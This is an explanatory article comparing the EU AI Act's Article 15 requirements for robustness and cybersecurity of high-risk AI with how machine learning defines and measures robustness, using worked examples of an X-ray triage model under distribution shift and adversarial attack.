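# Legal robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI compared with robustness in machine learning

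## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (AI Act), a general law on the sale and use of AI systems in the EU, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 15 requires the systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure, but the Act does not define robustness. Machine learning researchers call a model robust if it keeps performing well when the data it receives in use differ from its training data (distribution shift), or when someone has deliberately altered an input to make it err (an adversarial example). They have tests for both, which raises the question of whether a provider whose model passes such a test has met the legal duty.

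Article 15 applies to AI systems, and a model is usually one component of a system, alongside the software around it and the people who operate it. This wording gives some reason to doubt that robustness means the same thing in the Act as it does in machine learning.

### Providers, deployers and the two routes to high-risk status

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on standards for assessing robustness, describes the AI Act as a framework based on product safety, with obligations that depend on risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and imposes light duties or none on most AI systems.

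Those requirements fall mainly on the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the hospital is the deployer, and the software company, as the provider, must make sure the product meets Article 15.

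According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an AI system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. A system is high-risk if one of those laws covers it, either as a product in its own right or as a safety component of a product, and the same law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, the Medical Devices Regulation requires such an assessment for software that analyses scans to help doctors diagnose cancer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, clarified that software serving only convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

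The other way runs through Annex III, which lists eight areas of use:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment;
- access to essential services, such as credit;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- the administration of justice and democratic processes.

The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that matches and ranks job candidates. The Commission considers the tool high-risk because recruiters use its rankings as a primary input when they draw up a shortlist, even though they may override them. Some systems in the eight areas are not classified as high-risk because they pose no significant risk of harm. A provider who relies on this exception must document its assessment before the system goes on the market.

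### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The final version of Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, has five paragraphs. Some papers use the numbering of earlier drafts. For example, *Lost in Vagueness* cites the duty on errors and faults as Article 15.3, its number in the original proposal, but it is now Article 15(4).

Under Article 15(1), providers must build high-risk systems that are accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate level", and the systems' performance on all three counts must stay consistent over their whole lifecycle. The paragraph does not specify what level is appropriate. An earlier draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), explicitly tied the level to the system's intended purpose. Lawmakers removed that phrase from Article 15, but the change makes little practical difference because Article 8(1)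 requires providers to take account of the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art when they comply with Article 15 and the other requirements in its section.

**Paragraph 2** requires the European Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity by name. The explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes beside the article, draws a comparison with legal metrology, the body of EU law that keeps commercial measurements accurate. Paragraph 2 imposes nothing on providers, but it shows that lawmakers knew they were demanding levels of performance for which agreed measurements did not yet exist.

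**Paragraph 3** requires the provider to declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13(3), the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested and validated the system and which the deployer can expect. They must include any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect any of these levels. If the maker of the scan-reading software knows that accuracy falls on images from an older type of scanner, it must tell the hospital so in the instructions.

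**Paragraph 4** contains the core legal requirement for robustness. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its operating environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required systems to be resilient, without the qualification "as possible". The final wording allows for the fact that no system withstands every fault, but it still requires more than a moderate effort. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to make systems resilient. These can include measures other than better model training, which may not always be sufficient.

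The paragraph then gives technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. These terms come from conventional safety engineering. A second sensor that takes over when the first breaks is an example of redundancy, and Recital 75 describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies appear. Neither changes how the model itself responds to an unfamiliar input. Redundancy is optional, since the text uses "may".

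The rest of paragraph 4 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later receives. It applies only to systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs shape future inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an online guide for people who build AI systems, gives the example of a hiring assistant that is biased against applicants from one demographic group, so fewer of them get jobs. If the company retrains the assistant on its past outputs, the bias grows, even without a malfunction or an attack. Lawmakers still placed this problem under resilience, which suggests that they understood robustness to include a kind of unfairness that machine learning researchers would often study under another name.

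**Paragraph 5** contains the duty of legal cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The qualifier "as possible" is absent here. Instead, the provider's technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following:

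- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component that the provider uses in training;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake;
- confidentiality attacks, which aim to extract information from the system;
- model flaws, for which the paragraph offers no explanation.

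The last item fits the list badly because a flaw is a defect, not an attack. Recital 76 gives membership inference as an example of an attack on confidentiality, in which someone works out whether a particular record was in the training data. It also covers attacks that have little to do with machine learning, such as those through the system's other digital assets or the underlying computing infrastructure. A provider that protected the model against altered inputs but left the server unsecured would still fail to meet the cybersecurity requirement.

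*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15 and ties six of them to risks specific to AI. The other two concern process and documentation. In Article 13, which covers information for deployers, it ties only two of 16 requirements to such risks. It also finds that Article 15 addresses a wider range of AI-specific risks than any other article it examined. This range is part of why a single test is unlikely to cover Article 15.

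### How a provider shows that it complies

Article 15 does not specify any tests or thresholds. The EU usually regulates products this way. Under the New Legislative Framework, which dates from 2008, lawmakers write "essential requirements" that describe the result they want, and standards bodies work out the technical detail.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts most of the standards for the AI Act. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission reviews the substance of each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the legal provisions, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, Article 40(1) requires authorities to presume that a system which conforms to the standard also meets the requirements of the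 Act, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". For example, a standard that covered only data poisoning would give no presumption that a system meets the requirement on feedback loops.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may show compliance by other means, but must then demonstrate in full how its system meets the requirements. The presumption of conformity can also be challenged, so an authority with evidence that a system is unsafe can still act. Where suitable standards are missing, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" for the same requirements.

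A robustness test from the research literature carries no presumption of conformity unless a harmonised standard or a common specification incorporates it, but it can still serve as evidence. *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* obliges providers to test their systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose, and to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. If the maker of the scan-reading software tests its model on images from ten hospitals that supplied no training data, it must decide beforehand what error rate it will accept and be able to justify that rate for the diagnosis in question. A high score on a public benchmark unrelated to the product's use would be weak evidence of compliance.

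The provider then puts the system through a conformity assessment, the formal check that precedes the CE marking and sale. For Annex III systems the provider does this internally, except that some biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The provider of the ranking tool for job candidates therefore assesses the tool itself before selling it. For Annex I systems the procedure in the relevant product law applies, and Article 15 becomes part of it. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If there is no robustness standard to apply, the manufacturer may have to pay for an outside assessment.

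Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret unclear wording, but they create no duties of their own and cannot override an article. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which develops guiding questions for recruitment tools that use language models, presents Article 15 alongside Recitals 74 to 77, and anyone applying the article will probably consult both. Recital 75 includes "unexpected situations" among the things a system should withstand, while Article 15(4) mentions only errors, faults and inconsistencies. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties, while Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised" ones. A lawyer can use the recitals to argue for a broader or narrower reading of the article.

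### The 2026 amendment and the dates of application

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so lawmakers postponed both. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

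The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the same five paragraphs. However, several changes to other provisions affect the article's reach.

A new Article 42(3) of the AI Act repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under that law and fulfils its conditions counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Recital 77 of the AI Act already described this route, "without prejudice to the requirements related to robustness and accuracy". A provider may therefore be able to satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in paragraph 5 through a different law and still have to meet all the robustness requirements in paragraph 4, so whether a weakness falls under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 matters in practice.

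Other changes concern products under Annex I. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the application of Articles 9 to 15 may be limited because product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. Lawmakers also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The robustness duty for an AI safety component in an industrial robot will come from that regulation.

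If a provider has lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private company's hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market indefinitely without meeting Article 15. The European Union added no definition of a significant design change, so it is debatable whether retraining the model on new data counts as one when the software stays the same.

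## How machine learning defines and measures robustness

Article 15 leaves the choice of robustness tests to providers and standards bodies, and machine learning has many. Most compare a model's performance under ordinary conditions with its performance after the inputs change. *Lost in Vagueness* distinguishes "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes it should withstand. A filter that selects safe videos for children must above all keep harmful ones out, so its provider would test whether it still does so when the inputs change, even if it starts to reject some harmless videos.

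Researchers usually sort the changes by origin. Natural robustness concerns changes not meant to mislead the model, such as noise or new equipment, while adversarial robustness concerns inputs that an attacker has chosen. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the term can also cover attacks that extract the model or tamper with its training data, but the standard formulas deal only with altered inputs to a trained model.

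In an invented example, a company sells a model that sorts chest X-rays into "disease" and "healthy" so that radiologists can look at urgent cases first. The company tests it on 1,000 images from the hospital that supplied the training data. Of these, 100 show disease. The model correctly labels 90 of the 100 disease images and 855 of the 900 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 94.5% (945 of 1,000).

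### Expected loss and natural robustness

A loss function gives each prediction a penalty. In the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The expected loss, also called the risk, is the average penalty over all the cases that could arise:

> Risk(f, P) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from P

Here f is the model, x an image, y its true label, ℓ the loss function and E the average. P is the training distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of image and label at the home hospital. If the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the risk is the error rate.

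Nobody can compute this average exactly, because P covers images that have not been taken yet. The company estimates it from test images that were not used in training. The triage model made 55 mistakes on 1,000 test images, so its estimated risk is 0.055. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that developers often reuse the same test set over many rounds of development, which leaks information about it into training and makes the reported performance unrealistic.

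In use, the model meets images from a deployment distribution Q, which may differ from P. A model has natural robustness to the change from P to Q if this gap is small:

> Gap = Risk(f, Q) − Risk(f, P)

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) starts from the same two error rates and seeks an upper limit on the error under Q, given the error under P and a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

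Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner. The company collects 1,000 images from it, again with 100 that show disease. The model now correctly identifies 60 of the 100 diseased images and 873 of the 900 healthy ones. It is right on 933 images, or 93.3%, so the gap is 1.2 percentage points.

The accuracy result is limited evidence that the model is robust to the new scanner. With two sets of 1,000 images, chance often produces a difference of about one point, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a drop of about three points. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so it doesn't show that the model now misses 40 sick patients, up from 10. The figure also covers only one scanner at one hospital. Castro and colleagues note that if the differences between training and use have no limits, performance can be arbitrarily poor, so a claim of natural robustness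 means little unless the provider states the conditions it covers.

The measurement also requires labelled images from Q, but images in routine use arrive without a confirmed diagnosis. The company would have to pay radiologists to label the fresh set or wait for the results of later examinations.

A draft standard on statistical tests for neural networks from ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, uses the gap to set a pass mark. The provider sets the largest acceptable drop in performance before the test, and the system counts as robust to the change being tested if the measured drop is smaller. A small drop does not show that a model is good, because a useless model that labelled every X-ray "healthy" would be right on 900 of the 1,000 images from each scanner, giving 90% accuracy on both and no gap.

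### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Distributions can differ in several ways that require different remedies. The joint probability of an image x and its label y, p(x, y), equals both p(x) times p(y given x) and p(y) times p(x given y). Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, p(x) | The probability of each label for a given input, p(y given x) | The new hospital treats older patients, but an image of a given kind still indicates disease as often as before |
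| Label shift | The share of each label, p(y) | What the inputs with a given label look like, p(x given y) | Disease becomes more common during an outbreak |
| Concept shift | The probability of each label for a given input, p(y given x) | In the pure case, the mix of inputs, p(x) | Doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria, so the same image now counts as diseased |

Concept shift also occurs outside medicine. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news, where the correct label depends on the newspaper's location. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, consider concept shift the most severe type of shift because the relationship that the model learned no longer holds. They also list a fourth type, conditional shift, in which the same disease looks different in images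 from different settings.

Label shift can be serious even when the model's error rates on diseased and healthy images stay the same. Suppose only 1 person in 100 in a screening programme has the disease. Among 10,000 images, the triage model would detect 90 of the 100 diseased ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct, compared with two in three at the home hospital. Its accuracy would rise slightly, to 94.95%, so a test based on the drop in accuracy would detect no problem.

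A new scanner is a common example of covariate shift, but it fits the definition only if a given image still implies the same probability of disease. If the new scanner blurs small lesions, an image with no visible lesion is more likely than before to come from a sick patient, so p(y given x) has changed too. Abdelsamea and colleagues mention scanners under both covariate shift and conditional shift. Castro and colleagues use a separate term, acquisition shift, for changes in how the equipment records the patient's anatomy. The fall from 90 detected cases to 60 could mean that the new images contain less information about the disease. It could also mean that the model has not learned to use information that is still there, in which case training on images from the new scanner should help.

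Under covariate shift, developers can give more weight to the training images that are most typical of the new setting. Under label shift, they can correct for the change in how common the disease is, if they know its prevalence in the new setting. Neither correction solves concept shift, which Castro and colleagues expect may require someone to label the data again.

Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing what kind of shift has occurred. If the triage model starts flagging more patients, the cause could be an outbreak, a change in the images or a feedback loop. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that some methods that correct well for a change of scanner fail when the prevalence of disease has changed instead. The method it presents distinguished scanner changes, prevalence changes and mixtures of the two in tests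 on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images.

### Adversarial risk, the perturbation set and the threat model

Natural robustness compares average performance on two distributions. Adversarial risk keeps the original distribution and considers the most damaging change to each input:

> Adversarial risk(f, P) = E[ the largest ℓ(f(x + δ), y) for any δ in Δ ], where (x, y) comes from P

The symbol δ stands for a change to the image, and Δ, the perturbation set, contains all the changes that the attacker may make. The measure takes the greatest loss that a permitted change can cause on each image, and averages these losses over all images. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use this average as a substitute for the worst loss on any possible input, since finding that loss would require searching the entire input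 space.

When the penalty is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, adversarial risk is the share of images that the model gets wrong under at least one permitted change. The remaining share is the robust accuracy. Leaving an image unchanged also counts as a permitted change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

A common perturbation set uses an ℓ∞ limit, which restricts how much each pixel may change. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of ε = 4/255 lets an attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most four steps. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the overall size of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels strongly or many pixels slightly.

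The size limit has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same, as Uesato and colleagues point out. If a change erased every trace of a tumour from an X-ray, a model that answered "healthy" would be reading the image correctly. Small limits keep the labels valid, but they leave out much of what an attacker could do, such as rotating an image or covering part of it. A model that withstands one set of changes may fail on another. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading image classifiers against several sets and found that worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points lower than the average.

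The perturbation set is part of the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use a typical threat model in which the attacker knows the model's parameters and defences and may alter inputs within the size limit, but cannot change the training data. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. For the triage model, if the attacker only wants sick patients to pass as healthy, only the 100 images that show disease are relevant.

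Suppose the attacker wants any wrong answer and may change each pixel by up to four steps, and the model still gets 450 of the 1,000 home images right under every such change. The robust accuracy is then 45% and the adversarial risk is 0.55. Of the other 550 images, the model got 55 wrong before any change, and the attacker can make it get the remaining 495 wrong. Some researchers instead report an attack success rate, which leaves out the images the model already got wrong. Here it would be 495 out of 945, or 52%.

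Without an attacker, the model is right on 94.5% of the home images, so a robust accuracy of 45% does not mean that it fails on 55% of patients. The robust accuracy figure does not include any estimate of how likely an attack is. It counts an image as a failure whether one permitted change makes the model get it wrong or almost all of them do. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) criticises this kind of scoring because it favours defences that fully protect some inputs over defences that partly protect all of them, and proposes measuring the size of the set of changes that cause errors.

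### Attacks can only find failures

The figure of 450 is exact only because the example is invented. If each pixel can take nine values (four steps up, four steps down or no change), an image with a million pixels has nine to the power of one million permitted versions. Testers cannot try them all, so they search for a damaging one.

Projected gradient descent is a standard search method. It starts from the original image or a point near it and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. It then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss and brings any that exceed the limit back within it. Jung and Szyller repeat such steps 20 times. If the model's answer is wrong after the last step, the tester has a counterexample. If the answer is still right, the image may be stable, or the search may have missed a change that would cause an error.

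An attack therefore gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for comparing defended models, reports only these upper limits because, it argues, they are typically much closer to the true value than the lower limits that proofs can provide. It also warns that an unsuitable or badly configured attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

Uesato and colleagues showed how large this error can be. They attacked several published defences with a method that does not rely on gradients, because some defences make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The accuracy of one defence, PixelDefend, fell from 75% under its developers' attack to below 10% under the new one. Another fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples, stayed close to its original 47%. The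 size limits were the same, so the low scores came from better searches within the same sets.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned such experience into a checklist. Testers should design attacks specifically for the defence they are testing and check that the attacks work. Allowing larger changes to the input should make an attack succeed more often, and with very large changes the model should do no better than random guessing. If it does better, the attack is probably faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) adds that poor attacks could invalidate robustness claims made for regulatory purposes, and mentions the AI Act as a reason for better tests.

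Even a strong attack yields an average over the test set, which can hide especially weak points. To look for these, Jung and Szyller deliberately gave 1% of the training images a wrong label. After training, they took the images whose wrong label the model had learned and checked whether a permitted change could restore the original label. With a standard form of adversarial training, this worked for 91.1% of them, while an ordinary attack with the same size limit succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the chosen images were already close to the boundary between two classes and the surrounding training images still had correct labels, so one would expect these answers to be easy to reverse. The result shows that a model with a respectable average can have areas where small changes easily reverse its answers, but the 91.1% is not an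 estimate of the danger to ordinary images.

### Certificates prove stability

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the model's prediction for a particular input. Interval bound propagation, one of the simpler methods, starts with the range of values each pixel may take. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for "healthy" is above the highest possible score for "disease", no permitted change can turn the prediction from "healthy" to "disease".

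These ranges usually include combinations of values that could never occur, so the method may fail to certify a stable image. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) call such methods incomplete in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Complete methods always reach a definite answer given enough time, but in the worst case that time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Certificates give a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. Maleki and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises handwritten digits, whose robust accuracy could be at most 48%. A fast verification method certified only 14% of the images. A slower, more precise method certified 22%, but often failed to finish its calculation. When the researchers ran the fast method first and used the slower one only for the remaining images, they certified 36%, and the total time fell from 156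 minutes to 72. The model stayed the same throughout, so its robust accuracy was at least 36%, and the original 14% understated it by more than half.

The same applies to the triage model. An attack might succeed on 400 of the 945 correctly classified images and fail on the other 545, while a verifier might certify 380 as robust. The company would then know only that the robust accuracy lies between 38% and 54.5%, not that its true value is 45%.

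Attack results and certificates also differ in what would refute them. Jung and Szyller explain that one new adversarial example cannot disprove a reported robust accuracy of 90%, because that figure already allows for failures. However, a single counterexample within the permitted set does disprove a certificate for a given image. Randomised smoothing, which bases its prediction on many noisy copies of an input, gives a weaker certificate that holds only with high probability.

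Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. A typical task consists of a network, an image, a size limit and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the next edition, which aimed to compare the tools on speed and ability to handle large networks.

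A certificate may also not hold for the product the provider sells. Verifiers aim to bound the exact output of a network, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the precision and order of the calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences between computers and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks were designed to be malicious, so the result does not show that certificates for ordinary networks often fail. It does show that a proof about a network's exact output may not hold when the network runs on the hospital's computer.

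Finally, a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. On the test set, the company can compare each stable answer with the known diagnosis. For a new patient, it could certify at most that small changes to the image would not alter the model's answer. If the model has missed a tumour, the certificate would show only that the model would still miss it after such changes.

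### Why the three figures are not interchangeable

The triage model has an accuracy of 94.5% on the home images, 93.3% on images from the new scanner and 45% under attack. Each figure depends on the metric, the set of changes and the dataset as well as on the model. If the company halved the size limit on the attack's changes, the robust accuracy would stay the same or rise, even though the model had not improved. If it chose home images in which the disease was easier to see, all the figures for the home hospital would probably rise.

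Neither result can also be inferred from the other, because the new-scanner test contains no attacks and the attack test contains no images from the new scanner. Robust accuracy on the new scanner could be higher or lower than 45%, and measuring it would require another test. A model with higher robust accuracy is not always preferable. The useless model that labels every image "healthy" has a robust accuracy of 90%, twice that of the triage model, because no change to an image affects its answer.

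Researchers can define a small change to an image precisely, but this is harder for the job applications that a hiring tool reads. A tester could swap words for synonyms, as some studies of text classifiers do, but "managed" and "led" may not mean the same thing to a recruiter, and an applicant can rewrite an entire CV without changing any facts. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, argues that such problems are less clearly defined than the older ones with images, and harder to solve and evaluate. A provider of a text-based system would first have to decide which changes should leave the answer the same, because the formula for adversarial risk doesn't specify them.

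## The case for matching each legal term to one kind of machine learning robustness

Nolte and colleagues, who combine a legal analysis of the AI Act with a review of machine learning research, match natural robustness to legal robustness in Article 15(4) and adversarial robustness to legal cybersecurity in Article 15(5). Article 15(4) covers errors and faults, while Article 15(5) covers attempts by unauthorised third parties. The company in the X-ray example makes a similar distinction, with one figure for the new scanner and another for an attack.

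On this reading, the drop in accuracy from 94.5% to 93.3% on the new scanner is evidence about paragraph 4, and the robust accuracy of 45% is evidence about paragraph 5. A company that had measured only one of them would have no evidence about the other paragraph.

Nolte and colleagues offer the match as an explanatory heuristic and hold that legal terms have an autonomous meaning. A court would therefore interpret "robustness" from the wording, context and purpose of the Act, and would not be bound by a machine learning paper's definition. The match needs legal arguments, and the shared word "robustness" is not one of them, because the match places half of what machine learning researchers call robustness under the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

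### Accidents in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5

The two paragraphs describe different causes of failure. Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, which are unintended, as when an X-ray detector wears out. It mentions interaction with people and other systems as a particular source of them, which would cover a radiographer who positions a patient badly or a hospital database that sends images in the wrong format. Paragraph 5 concerns "attempts" by third parties to change how a system behaves by "exploiting" its vulnerabilities, and both words imply a purpose. Machine learning researchers distinguish natural from adversarial robustness in much the same way.

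The European Commission sorts the duties the same way in its summary of Article 15. It associates resilience with errors, inconsistencies and faults, and cybersecurity with poisoning and adversarial examples. The summary is not legally binding.

The structure of the article also supports the match. If paragraph 4 covered attacks as well, a single adversarial example would fall under two duties with different standards. Paragraph 4 would require the system to be "as resilient as possible" to it, while paragraph 5 would require only solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Courts tend to avoid readings that make part of a provision redundant, and this one would leave paragraph 5 with little effect.

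The compliance route through the Cyber Resilience Act also supports the match, because it covers the cybersecurity requirements but not those on robustness. Under the match, the X-ray company would still have to deal with new scanners, but it would not have to justify its defence against altered images a second time. If robustness also covered attacks, the route would save the company much less work.

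Fitting distribution shift into paragraph 4 takes more interpretation. A new scanner that works as its maker intended is neither an error nor a fault. One could plausibly call the difference between the old and new images an inconsistency in the operating environment, or say that it causes errors within the system. Recital 75, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports both readings by mentioning fail-safe plans for operation "outside certain predetermined boundaries". A machine learning engineer could easily apply that phrase to data unlike the training data.

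*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* gives less support for matching paragraph 4 to distribution shift. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research labelled the risks behind the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and two researchers merged the labels, keeping only those they could trace directly to the text. The resulting list of 40 risk sources does not explicitly include distribution shift. There may still be a legal duty to plan for it, because the raters were not lawyers and the analysis left out the recitals. But a provider cannot cite an explicit mention of distribution shift in paragraph 4, as it can cite the mention of adversarial examples in paragraph 5.

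### The attacks that paragraph 5 names

Article 15(5) uses vocabulary from machine learning, and its explanation of adversarial examples is close to that of researchers, so the match between legal and technical terms is strongest here. An engineer who searches the literature for "adversarial examples" will find attacks, defences and certificates that deal with the problem Article 15(5) describes.

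*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* traces a separate risk source to each of the five items in the paragraph's list of AI-specific vulnerabilities. It traces only two risk sources to paragraph 4, one of which concerns feedback loops. It also notes that lawmakers specified accuracy and robustness in less detail than some of the attacks, and suggests they chose to leave those concepts to harmonised standards.

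The other named attacks match adversarial robustness less closely. The formula for adversarial risk covers only altered inputs to a trained model. Someone who poisons the training data acts before that model exists, so a robust accuracy of 45% doesn't indicate whether the X-ray company would notice 200 false labels in the next batch of training images. Poisoning falls under adversarial robustness only in the wider sense that some researchers give the term. The match still holds in that sense, but the provider needs several tests for paragraph 5, including the familiar one with slightly altered images.

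### How attacks moved from robustness to cybersecurity

The separation in Article 15 was a choice, because earlier EU documents had arranged the same ideas differently. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the Commission, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published ethics guidelines in which "technical robustness and safety" was one of seven requirements. PANELFIT, a research project that used the guidelines in its own advice on data protection, lists the four parts of that requirement:

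- resilience to attack and security;
- a fallback plan and general safety;
- accuracy;
- reliability and reproducibility.

Resilience to attack was thus part of robustness, and the experts put it first. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, which adapts the guidelines' questions, mentions cyber-attacks under "resilience to attack and security". Under the same heading, it asks whether anyone has verified how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments. That heading therefore covers both a test with a new scanner and a test with an attacker.

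The Commission kept this arrangement in its White Paper on AI of February 2020. It proposed six kinds of requirement for high-risk AI, including "robustness and accuracy" but not cybersecurity. Under that heading it listed the ability to deal with errors or inconsistencies and, separately, resilience against "overt attacks" and subtler attempts to manipulate data or algorithms. The Commission therefore already distinguished accidents from attacks, but it put both under one heading.

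In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, with cybersecurity in the title of Article 15 and a separate paragraph for attacks. Soon afterwards EnCaViBS, a University of Luxembourg project on cybersecurity law, described the proposal as requiring technical solutions for cybersecurity that include measures against such attacks. The drafters had replaced an arrangement in which robustness included resilience to attack with one in which attacks had their own category. This supports matching each legal term to one kind of machine learning robustness, because it would be odd to make that change and still mean "robustness" in the old, wide sense.

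However, the move was not complete in 2021. A compromise text of 29 November 2021 from the Council of the EU (2021), which represents the member states' governments, still contained a recital from the Commission's proposal. Under that recital, technical robustness included resilience against "malicious actions that may compromise the security of the AI system". The next recital covered data poisoning and adversarial attacks under cybersecurity. A reader of both recitals could reasonably have concluded that attacks came under both terms.

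The final version of the robustness recital, now Recital 75, is better evidence for the match than the 2021 proposal. It no longer mentions malicious actions, which removes attacks from its account of robustness. It also traces harmful behaviour to limitations within a system "or the environment in which the systems operate", whereas the 2021 version mentioned only limitations of the system. The new wording more readily covers changes in a system's surroundings, such as a new scanner.

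It is unclear how much the drafting history proves. None of the recitals on robustness and cybersecurity in the Council's text explains why attacks needed a separate category. The drafters may have wanted to narrow the meaning of robustness, or only to give cybersecurity more prominence. The older, wider idea of robustness also survives in Recital 27 of the final Act, on which the opposing reading relies. Courts can use drafting history to confirm what a provision means, but it would be a weak basis for overriding the wording.

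### Article 55 and the duty for general-purpose models

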